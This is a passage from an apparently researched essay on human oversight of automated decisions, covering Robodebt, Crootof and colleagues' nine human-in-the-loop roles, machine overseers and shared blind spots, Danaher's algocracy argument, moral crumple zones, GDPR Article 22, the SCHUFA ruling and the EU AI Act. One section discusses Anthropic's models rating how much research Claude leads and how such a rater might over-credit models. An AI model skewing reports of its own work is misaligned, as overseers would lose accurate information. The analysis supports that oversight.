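Owners inside the agencies may also share their employers' interest in keeping a scheme going. The commission recommended an independent body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and UTS (2023) reports that the government accepted this. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the later reforms protect individual rights better and show promise against systemic harm, though that promise is untested. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural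 causes of that harm.

A pause can give an owner time to act, but it helps only if something useful happens during it. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because traders and their programs could change their orders. Robodebt's pause was much longer. The department suspended the online scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with its operation and resumed it after the Ombudsman's finding in April. The Ombudsman had months to examine the scheme but received a misleading account of the legal advice.

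The harm from halting a system also depends on what stops. Suspending debt notices causes the government some delay, whereas suspending benefit payments can leave a household without food. An agency could therefore set a low threshold for halting debt notices and a much higher one for halting payments. It would have been reasonable to halt Robodebt when it grew from about 1,000 people in the last part of its limited release to 20,000 notices a week.

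A limit on volume acts as a partial pause. Suppose programmers produce 100 changes a week and reviewers can read 60 properly. If the company accepts only reviewed changes, the queue will grow by 40 a week, and managers will have to hire reviewers, reduce output or exempt low-risk changes. Without the limit, reviewers will probably skim to keep up. The company that He and colleagues studied would have given up some of its extra output under such a rule, at least until it found more reviewers.

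Limits on reuse are harder to set. A rule restricting data to their original purpose would have prevented Robodebt. It would also have prevented the old reviews, which used the same tax data to find real overpayments, and much of the research that Leonelli wants to encourage.

A more useful limit concerns what those receiving the data may do based on it. Under the old Australian procedure, a mismatch justified asking the welfare recipient and the employer about it, whereas under Robodebt it could justify a demand for money. A rough location may be good enough for choosing the language of a web page, but not for sending officers to a house.

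The owner of an interface could state in one line what its data may be used for, such as "may open an inquiry, may not establish a debt", and have the software enforce it. Anyone who wanted to do more would have to ask for an exception, so the owner would learn of a new use before it affected anybody, even if the people who first collected the data could not have predicted it.

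## What the human is there for, and whether a machine could do it

Software can enforce a limit on how an agency uses data, and it can compare the labels on two registers faster than any clerk. It is also getting better at finding mistakes. Whether the benefits agency still needs people at these points depends on what it wants them to do there.

### Nine roles

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely say what that person should achieve. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding the person works. They distinguish nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once.

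| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | A reviewer cancels a mistaken accusation of fraud |
| Resilience | Limit the damage when the system fails | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A claimant puts her case to an official before she loses her benefit |
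| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the result | A doctor who may reject the software's advice answers for the treatment |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An agency points to its named reviewer when journalists ask about the software |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each automated trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A haulage firm keeps drivers in trucks that could drive themselves |
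| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures and explains the result |

A better machine could take over much of the corrective role. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, send them questionnaires and, if they did not reply, begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but even if the reviewers accounted for the whole improvement, a machine might well do better than a check that leaves 44 per cent of accusations wrong.

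Correction can also mean adjusting a sound general estimate to one person's circumstances. A program that calculates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows the patient would catch the error, but so would a program that included a question about transfusions. Correcting bias is harder to hand over to a machine, because people disagree about what counts as bias. A program can apply a definition of fairness to 40,000 files, but somebody has to choose it.

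A machine could also fill the resilience and interface roles if it performed well enough. A second program could pull the plane out of its dive if it did not rely on the same faulty sensor as the first, and a language model can already do much of the tax adviser's explaining. Friction requires only delay, so a rule that held every trade for one second would, without fatigue, slow a market as surely as a human approver.

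Justification is a less clear case. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, but it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from elsewhere. Human reasons can also be worthless. If a caseworker invents an explanation for a score she does not understand, the claimant learns nothing about why the agency refused the claim. A reason is useful to the claimant if disproving it would change the decision. Software could give such a reason, but a caseworker without the power to change anything could not.

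There are two versions of the argument from dignity. On the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because she can listen to an explanation, consider unusual circumstances and let the claimant object. A sufficiently good machine might also do these things. On the stronger version, a machine's decision about something important in a person's life reduces that person to data, however accurate the decision is, and only a human decision-maker can avoid this. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the stronger view "neo-Luddite".

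One defence of the stronger version points to what the human adds. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses role-reversible judgment, an idea developed by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. The idea is that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the laws they apply. A caseworker who refuses a supplement today could need one next year, but the software never will. This reason for having human judges does not depend on their accuracy. It is weaker in practice when the decision-makers are very unlikely ever to be in the claimant's position.

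A machine cannot fill the remaining roles. It cannot be the person who answers for a refusal, a role that matters to the claimant only if that person had some power over the decision. It also cannot keep a driver in work. Protecting jobs may be a good aim, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that it puts the interests of the person in the loop ahead of those of the people the system affects. If human drivers cause more accidents, protecting their jobs puts other road users at greater risk. The stand-in role is the hardest to justify, because it protects nobody to have an official there only as evidence that a human is involved.

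### The case for machine overseers

The argument for letting machines oversee machines has three premises. Oversight exists to reduce error and harm. Some systems are already better than people at their task, so people oversee them badly. And a suitable machine would oversee them better. If all three are true, insisting on a human overseer means accepting more mistakes than necessary.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, approaches the question from operations management. He wants organisations to decide what oversight has to do before they decide who should do it. They could then compare people and machines on speed, reliability, cost and precision, and combine them where neither is better at everything. He questions the assumption that a human overseer is the safe choice, because a person may be ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous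 manager, and so may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. His examples of machine overseers include software that supervises nuclear plant operators and software that looks for bias in judges' decisions.

Machines can already do some checks that people seldom have time for. In the CORE-Bench test, an AI model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is a real check on a paper, but it cannot show that the research question was sensible.

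Companies can also have a strong commercial reason to automate review, whether or not machines do it better than people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this with Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, software that writes it instantly makes the whole process only five times faster, because the two hours of review remain. Any further gain has to come from faster review.

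### Oversight as control of a controller

Salgado-Criado makes his version of the argument in terms of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A controller acts on a system, observes the result and adjusts. In a factory, the controller is the staff and procedures that run production. Oversight is a second feedback loop, which controls the controller. For example, a quality committee watches the output and changes the procedures when they stop working.

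On this view, a caseworker who approves each refusal is part of the controller, along with the software, and is not an overseer. Someone outside the loop must watch both and be able to take control away from either. Putting the caseworker inside the loop and calling her the overseer is a design mistake, because she lacks the distance to judge an arrangement she is part of. This use of "oversight" is narrower than usual, but it helps to explain why a caseworker with authority over every file can still miss a fault in the cut-offs.

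The scheme repeats at each level. Operations managers oversee the team that uses the software, the board oversees the managers, and regulators oversee the company. If one level does nothing, the next one up has to do its job, usually later and with less information. The diagram does not require a person at any level, which makes it useful to someone arguing for machine overseers.

Salgado-Criado also interviewed ten executives in Spain in 2023, in airlines, hotels, banking and retail. Some of what they described as oversight had purposes other than correcting errors. One retailer's pricing model was set up to maximise margins, so somebody had to change it directly when shops needed to clear excess stock. A hotel chain's software chose photographs that sold rooms well but did not suit the brand, so the marketing manager had it adjusted. During the pandemic a bank relaxed its lending rules,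 which helped many small companies survive.

In the first two cases, the software had done what its owners asked. A second program with the same objective would have approved the prices and the photographs. The managers intervened because they wanted something the objective left out, or no longer wanted what it included. An organisation could catch many such cases by giving a machine overseer more objectives, but it would have to know those objectives in advance. So the first premise of the argument is too narrow even in ordinary business, where dignity and legal rights may not be at stake.

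### Shared blind spots and the checker's checker

The third premise is true only if the overseer can see the mistakes that the system makes. Suppose the benefits software makes 100 mistakes. In tests on mistakes from many different sources, a machine overseer catches 90 per cent and a caseworker 60 per cent. But the machine overseer learned from the same old files as the software, and cannot recognise half of the software's mistakes at all:

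| Who checks | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 60 | 40 |
| Machine overseer, no shared blind spots | 90 | 10 |
| Machine overseer, blind to half the mistakes | 45 | 55 |
| The same machine overseer, then the caseworker | 78 | 22 |

The machine is generally a better checker than the caseworker, but it is worse for this system. At these rates, it loses its advantage once it shares more than a third of the software's mistakes. The last row assumes that the caseworker is as good at finding the mistakes the machine missed as at finding others. The figures exclude correct decisions that a checker wrongly changes.

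The agency can measure how much the two programs' errors overlap by running both on files whose correct answers it knows from another source. It should test its staff the same way, because software that learned from their decisions may share their blind spots, as with the clerks who rejected changed surnames. Shared blind spots are a reason not to choose an overseer, human or machine, that resembles the system.

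A machine overseer also needs overseeing. If each overseer in a chain misses one in ten of the failures that reach it, one overseer lets through 10 per cent of failures, two let through 1 per cent and three let through 0.1 per cent, so a long chain is quite safe. But if all of them miss the same 2 per cent of failures, at least 2 per cent get through, however many overseers the agency adds.

The same arithmetic applies to chains of people. Above the caseworker are a supervisor, directors, ministers and finally voters. The chain ends with voters because they are entitled to decide what the agency is for, even though they are no better than a caseworker at reading payslips. Greater accuracy would not give a machine that right.

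The ten executives whom Salgado-Criado interviewed seem to have worked on a similar principle. None reported an AI system overseen only by another machine. They always assigned a person, mainly so that somebody would be accountable. The interviews took place before companies had much experience of today's AI agents, and ten executives cannot represent all of industry. But the interviews do show that organisations were choosing human overseers for a reason other than accuracy.

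### A company's models rate their own work

In a recent example of machine assessment, Anthropic published an index in September 2026 of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

A model used as a rater might give models too much credit. Suppose it wrongly credits Claude with 10 per cent of the work that people led, and misses 10 per cent of the work that Claude led. If Claude's true share is 20 per cent, the rater correctly counts 18 percentage points and wrongly adds 8, for an estimated share of 26 per cent.

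The February figure provides some reassurance. A rater that wrongly classed a tenth of human-led work as led by Claude would have reported about 10 per cent that month, even if Claude had led nothing. The reported figure was well below that, so if the rater made this error at the same rate in both months, the rate must have been well below a tenth. But the rate might have changed. In February most work may have been plainly human-led, whereas by August much of it could have been a mixture that is hard to classify, and a small bias in favour of Claude would affect those cases.

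People could rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. This would reveal some kinds of bias, but their ratings would need to be reliable too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, refers to METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. If staff and model disagreed about who led a project, neither would automatically be right. They might disagree because "leads" is vague, in which case the term would need a better definition.

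Someone outside the company would have trouble doing any of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the figure and admitting how it was made. The trend may well be real, since the rater's habits would have to change a great deal to account for a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. The exact share is much less certain, and an independent assessor would need access to the underlying work to determine it.

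### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Accuracy would not answer every objection to automated decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that a government can lose legitimacy by relying on algorithms even when their results are good. He takes the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it for organisations in which algorithms structure what people can do, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. Danaher uses it for systems of government that work this way, though people may still be present in them. He does not mean that computers have seized power.

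His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.

This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy. The argument does not depend on privacy, because even if everyone had agreed to having their data collected, they might still be unable to follow what the government did with it.

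The first premise rests on a view of what entitles a government to coerce people. Danaher thinks both the results and the procedure count, while some philosophers think only one of them does. A procedure that tortured witnesses would be wrong even if it produced more accurate verdicts, and one that treated everybody with respect would be hard to defend if it reliably led to disaster. Participation and understanding are therefore valuable, but a government may have to give up some of them to get better outcomes.

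To illustrate the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the aim is efficiency, but nobody can keep track of the barcodes and free shelves, so they cannot find anything unless the software plots a route. He fears that public administration could end up like this as it adopts one convenient system after another.

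The argument is weakest on how much people need to understand. Danaher thinks a taxpayer must be able to examine and dispute the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Telling her what the program does is not enough, though he does not demand that citizens follow every calculation. He thinks this will be exceptionally difficult because of commercial and official secrecy, because machine learning produces rules nobody wrote, and because algorithms build on one another.

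Not all machine learning is so opaque. Peters points out that many of the models scientists use, such as decision trees and logistic regression, are transparent and fully explainable. The benefits agency could choose a model of this kind. If that model were one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, the agency would make 400 more mistakes a year among its 40,000 applications, and would have to decide whether claimants' ability to dispute the factors justified the extra mistakes. If the two models were equally accurate, the choice would be easy. Danaher would add that a model is transparent enough for politics only if the people it affects can understand it, whereas specialists often call a model transparent when other specialists can understand it.

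### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist the systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is feasible, because the technology is everywhere and people stop noticing it. More importantly, he thinks it could be wrong. An understaffed tax office that gives up its software will miss tax evasion, and public services will lose the revenue. He also takes seriously Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' hidden prejudices, although he recognises that software can reproduce them.

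The alternative is to keep the systems and keep people involved. Danaher considers four ways to do this. The first is human review, which fails if the system is too complex for anyone to understand. If experts can understand it, ordinary citizens and courts still have to rely on them. This replaces rule by algorithm with what the philosopher David Estlund calls epistocracy, rule by those who know more.

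Danaher earlier proposed using drugs or implants to improve people's reasoning, but he now rejects this as a solution on its own. Making everyone as clever as the cleverest human would reduce the power of experts, but would not help with a system beyond all human understanding. Another idea is sousveillance, in which citizens record the authorities with cameras and other devices. However, a claimant who recorded every conversation with the agency might still not know how it had calculated her score.

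The last proposal is to give everyone their own algorithm. This was fairly speculative in 2016, but a claimant can now ask a language model to explain a refusal letter and draft an appeal. Danaher's objections still apply. The claimant's assistant lacks the agency's past files, she depends on the company that built it, and she may simply follow its advice. He observes that strong players in human-computer chess teams could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. A partnership that works best when the human defers is a poor model of participation. But an appeal differs from a chess game because the claimant has information that neither machine has, such as why she worked overtime in March.

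Danaher concludes, without much optimism, that the most promising answer combines human review with some form of enhancement. The law would restrict governments to systems that experts can understand, and enhancement would stop the experts from becoming a ruling class. The legal restriction is much more practical than the enhancement.

An obvious objection is that government was opaque long before it used algorithms, since hardly anyone understands all the rules and expert advice behind the decisions that affect them. In *Algorithmic governance*, Danaher, Hogan and colleagues themselves place the new systems in a history going back to Max Weber's account of the state as an organisation that divides its work like a factory. They regard the differences as largely ones of degree, in speed, scale and reach. Danaher answers that existing deference to experts is a compromise, which people should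 overcome if they can, and that data mining may widen the gap between those who control the systems and everyone else.

The answer is fair, but if opacity is a matter of degree, each system has to be judged by whether it leaves people understanding less than they did before. Software does not always do so. The caseworkers who treated the same overtime differently in two towns may not have been able to say why, and an official can at least rerun a program with one fact changed, which is impossible with a caseworker's memory. Participation is harder to recover. A claimant could argue with the caseworker, however unfair his habits were, so an agency that removes him has to provide somebody else who will listen and can act on what the claimant says.

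### Knowledge that people cannot follow

Scientists also use results whose derivation nobody can follow, and they can judge these by how well they work, as doctors did with aspirin. Some philosophers add that scientific progress has often forced researchers to give up older ideas of what understanding means. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than people could practically check by hand.

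Human experts also do not fully understand how they reach their conclusions. An experienced caseworker may suspect that a payslip is forged before she can say what is wrong with it. If science required its practitioners to have that understanding, it would have had to exclude much ordinary skill. On this view, researchers can use a machine's results without claiming that it has shown them how the world really is.

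This attitude is reasonable for a prediction that an experiment can test, or for a theorem about maps, which a mathematician mainly needs to be true. It is less help to a claimant who has lost an income, because she also needs to know what she would have to disprove.

Even scientists rely on more than a record of correct results. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that researchers must trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, and that they can place this trust only in agents who can take responsibility for what they do. On this view, neither an instrument nor an AI model can take such responsibility. One proposed solution treats the scientist and the model as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. Koskinen argues that this still fits poorly with the usual account of trust, because the scientist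 would be vouching for a part of the work that is opaque to her. A caseworker who signs a refusal she cannot explain is in a similar position.

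## Who answers for the outcome, and where the law requires a person

Bank staff also sign refusals they cannot explain. In a hypothetical case, Marta applies for a loan of €5,000. A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records, has attached a stranger's unpaid phone bill to her name. A scoring firm buys the broker's records and gives her a credit score of 41 out of 100. Without the bill, she would have scored 56. The bank refuses applicants who score below 50. The clerk who confirms the refusal has two minutes for the case and sees only the score.

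When Marta complains, each party has a truthful answer. The broker did not refuse anybody a loan, the scoring firm only supplied a number, the bank relied on a specialist, and the clerk followed the rule.

### Responsibility and accountability

Leonelli defines responsibility as the moral obligation to see that a particular task is done adequately. It usually comes with a job or social role, as when a father is responsible for bringing up his children. Accountability is the duty to justify an action to others and answer for its results afterwards. People can have responsibilities without having to justify themselves to anyone, and whether they are accountable depends on legal and social arrangements.

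In Marta's case, the two might fall as follows:

| | Responsible for | Most likely to have to justify itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Data broker | Attaching debts to the right people | The firms that buy its records |
| Scoring firm | Producing scores that predict repayment | The banks that buy its scores |
| Bank | Deciding how far to rely on the score, and giving staff the means to check it | Marta and the bank's regulators |
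| Clerk | Checking what she can see and reporting doubts | Her manager |

The broker did its task badly, but Marta may never have heard of the broker. The clerk, whose name may be on the letter, did her task more or less as the bank defined it. So the people Marta can most easily reach did not make the mistake.

Leonelli thinks it can be unfair to hold individuals accountable for their part in a long chain of data work, because they usually lack the means to judge the consequences when they make their decisions. She does not conclude that they have no responsibility. The broker's programmer could have known that a loose matching rule would mix up people with the same name, even if he could not have known that it would keep Marta from getting a loan.

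### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it. Drawing on her idea, Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system can stay in use because someone else has taken the blame.

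People who oversee automated systems can be blamed when something goes wrong. At a sports stadium, two firearms got past an automated security scanner, and the explanation given was "human error". In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber expected the car's operator to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake for the whole journey, without touching either, because touching them would switch off the self-driving mode. After the crash, she faced criminal liability and Uber did not, despite allegations that the company's technology was flawed and its safety culture poor.

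The nearest person gets blamed partly because her action is easy to find. The bank's records show which clerk confirmed Marta's refusal and at what time. They contain nothing about the broker's matching rule, which somebody may have written years ago at another company.

One way to recognise a moral crumple zone is to ask whether a careful colleague in the same position would have made the same mistake. Any clerk given two minutes and a single number would have refused Marta, so disciplining this one would not prevent the next mistake. The Uber operator's case is less clear because she was not watching the road. She may have deserved some blame and still have received more than her share.

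### Does blame require control?

The argument for not blaming the clerk is that she could not have prevented the outcome, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have prevented. Most people accept this principle in everyday life and would not blame a passenger for a train's derailment.

One objection is that the clerk, unlike the passenger, took a job that consists of checking. Someone who accepts an oversight role accepts its duties, a view supported by Leonelli's definition of responsibility, which ties obligations to roles. A lifeguard is not excused for a drowning because she was reading. Lacking control at the critical moment is not always an excuse either, since a drunk driver who could not brake in time is still to blame for having driven.

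The objection works for duties that a person can carry out. If the swimming pool's manager asks one lifeguard to watch six pools, she may agree, but she still cannot see all of them. The bank can write into the clerk's contract that she is responsible for the accuracy of every refusal, but she still will not know whose phone bill it was. The clerk did accept a smaller duty to use the information she has and to tell her manager if she cannot do the job properly. If she knew that the bank kept reversing refusals of people with common surnames and she said nothing, she would be to blame for her silence, though still not for the broker's mistake.

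It also matters whether the clerk had a real choice. If she learned about the two-minute limit only after leaving her previous job, she agreed to it in a much weaker sense than a pilot who trained for years to supervise an autopilot agreed to that role.

Blaming one party for an outcome need not reduce another's blame. A court can find that an operator should have watched the road without finding the company any less at fault for a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues would hold operators liable for malice or serious negligence, but add that designers must also guard against both. They worry that staff will assume the machine is right while its designers rely on staff to catch its mistakes.

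The argument from control is therefore useful for showing who should not be blamed, but it cannot determine who must put things right. The bank may owe Marta a new decision even if nobody who works there is to blame.

### The trade-off between responsibility and explainability

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an automated system causes harm and nobody can find a person who is properly responsible for it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that putting a person into the system can close this gap, but involves a trade-off, because set-ups that make responsibility easier to assign reveal less about how the system reached its result.

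When the clerk only accepts or rejects a finished score, her contribution is clear, but the calculation behind the score remains hidden. If the bank instead buys software that has her answer a dozen questions during the calculation, such as whether Marta's job is permanent, the record of questions and answers shows much more about the reasons for the refusal. But if two answers were wrong, it may be unclear which of them led to the refusal.

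Take an applicant whose income the clerk has entered too low, which costs 12 points, and whose permanent job the employer has reported as temporary, which costs 15. The bank still requires 50 points:

| Score with both mistakes | Income corrected | Job corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 53 | 56 | 68 |
| 30 | 42 | 45 | 57 |

At 41 points, correcting either mistake would have produced a loan, so the clerk and the employer can each say that the bank would have approved the applicant without the other's mistake. At 30 points, correcting only one mistake would have changed nothing, so each can say that the bank would have refused the applicant anyway. A complete record of the calculation does not settle how to divide responsibility between them, because both mistakes contributed to the refusal.

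Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but they argue this in general terms and do not measure the trade-off. An engineer could recover much of the lost clarity by rerunning the case with one answer changed at a time, as in the table. This method is limited because a different answer may prompt the software to ask a question that nobody answered at the time.

A better explanation also requires giving up less clarity about responsibility than the word "trade-off" suggests. In the simpler set-up, it is easy to establish who approved the refusal but much harder to establish who caused it. If the bank blames the clerk because hers is the only name on file, it has assigned responsibility clearly but wrongly.

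Courts sometimes have to assign liability without knowing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Workers had developed it after exposure to asbestos at several employers, and no one could show which employer had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. A worker who had spent 20 years with one employer and ten with each of two others would recover half the compensation from the first and a quarter from each of the others.

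Chiodo and colleagues suggest that such cases could inspire rules for automated systems, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent of years of exposure. A broker supplies one record out of fifty, but that record may account for the whole refusal. Proportional shares also leave the victim without full compensation if one company has gone bankrupt. Later in 2006, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act, so that a worker could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, who could then seek contributions from the rest. This would be the better model for Marta, because she would not have to work out who did what before anyone helped her.

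### Article 22 and the clerk's signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

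The law therefore provides for a person either to take part before the decision is made, so that it is not solely automated, or to step in afterwards if the affected person asks.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that official European guidelines try to keep a signature alone from satisfying the earlier requirement. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider sources of information besides the automated result. By this standard, Marta's refusal was solely automated because the clerk had no other source to consider, whatever her formal authority.

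The GDPR holds the data controller accountable for this, not the clerk. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This gives staff some protection against becoming a crumple zone that takes the blame for the system's failures, but Levitina points out that the GDPR sets no standards for the quality of the human decision. A bank has to provide a reviewer who can change the result, but it does not have to show that her changes are improvements.

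Levitina also points out that banks have an incentive to present a clerk's review as meaningful. If a bank can argue that it is, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the bank may conclude that it need not tell applicants about the software. Adding a weak human check could therefore leave Marta with fewer rights than full automation would, because she could hardly challenge the bank's claim without knowing that software was involved.

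Levitina's remedy is to tell people in every case about the automated part of the decision and how much a person contributed. This seems right, and the bank could do it in the refusal letter: "Our software scored your application, and an employee confirmed the result without seeing your records." If the bank would be embarrassed to send that sentence, it has a reason to change what the employee does. Levitina also wants organisations to assess their reviewers' skills and performance when they assess the software's risks.

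### How the SCHUFA ruling moved the decision

A chain of companies creates another way round Article 22. The scoring firm can say that it makes no decisions, and the bank can say that one of its staff makes them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German company that calculated the score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so she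 went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether somebody gets credit.

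The CJEU also explained that if only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The bank would have to explain, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA produced the score, so OQ would not get an explanation from either company.

In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a commentary for lawyers, Boardman notes that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The ruling therefore places a duty on the company that knows how the score is produced. The CJEU describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. German law has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it regulates how companies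 use a score and not how they produce one.

Under this ruling, Marta could ask the scoring firm for meaningful information about how it reached 41, and might find the phone bill there. But the ruling covers only the score. The broker supplied a record, not a probability, so its work would be hard to describe as a decision about her credit. The broker still has a general duty under the GDPR to keep personal data accurate, but this helps Marta only once she knows the broker exists.

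The phrase "determining role" also makes the scoring firm's legal position depend on its customers. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks. One refuses 99 per cent of applicants who score below 50, while the other investigates each of these applicants and lends to a third of them. The score seems to be a decision at the first bank and perhaps only advice at the second, although the firm did the same work for both. The firm may have to ask its customers how they use the score before it knows its duties.

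Chiodo and colleagues think the courts treated a weak human decision at the end of the process as no decision at all, and that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem by involving a person throughout. That is possible, but the CJEU based its reasoning on how strongly the score determined the refusals, and said little about what bank staff did. If a clerk answered twenty questions and then refused everybody with a score below 50, the score would be as decisive as before.

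### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make further rules about which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

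This puts into statute an idea that the European guidelines had added to the word "solely", but the consequences of failing the test are milder. Article 22 prohibits significant automated decisions by default, whereas the British rules generally permit them if the organisation informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

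Marta's refusal would probably fail the British test too, because her profile determined the outcome before the clerk saw the case. Cases will be harder when the clerk sometimes disagrees with the software. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a clerk is barely looking, so a court would need to know how long she spent on each file, what she could see, and how she dealt with refusals known to be wrong.

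### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness, whereas the GDPR's rules on human involvement apply to decisions about a person. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable tools, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

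As adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

This division helps locate a failure. If the software cannot show the clerk which debt lowered Marta's score, the provider has probably designed it badly. If the software can show this but the bank gives the clerk too little time to look, the bank has failed to support her. Neither article makes competence the clerk's legal duty. The list in Article 26 resembles the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but it omits the overseer's intentions and covers time only if "support" includes it.

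The roles are harder to assign when a bank buys scores instead of software. If the bank runs the scoring firm's program itself, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the firm runs its own program and sends the bank a number, the firm may well be both provider and deployer, and the clerk who receives the number may not be overseeing an AI system in the Act's sense. The GDPR would still apply to the refusal.

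None of these duties binds a credit scorer yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for credit assessment would have begun. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
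|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit assessment and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from then on |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

For credit, the rule for existing systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 could use it for years without being subject to Article 26, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. Lawyers will presumably argue about whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. A public benefits agency with a high-risk system loses this exemption after August 2030.

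The amendment also relaxed a more general rule on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. A stricter rule requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but it does not yet apply to a clerk who confirms credit scores, so only the weaker rule covers her for now.

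### Three kinds of overseer

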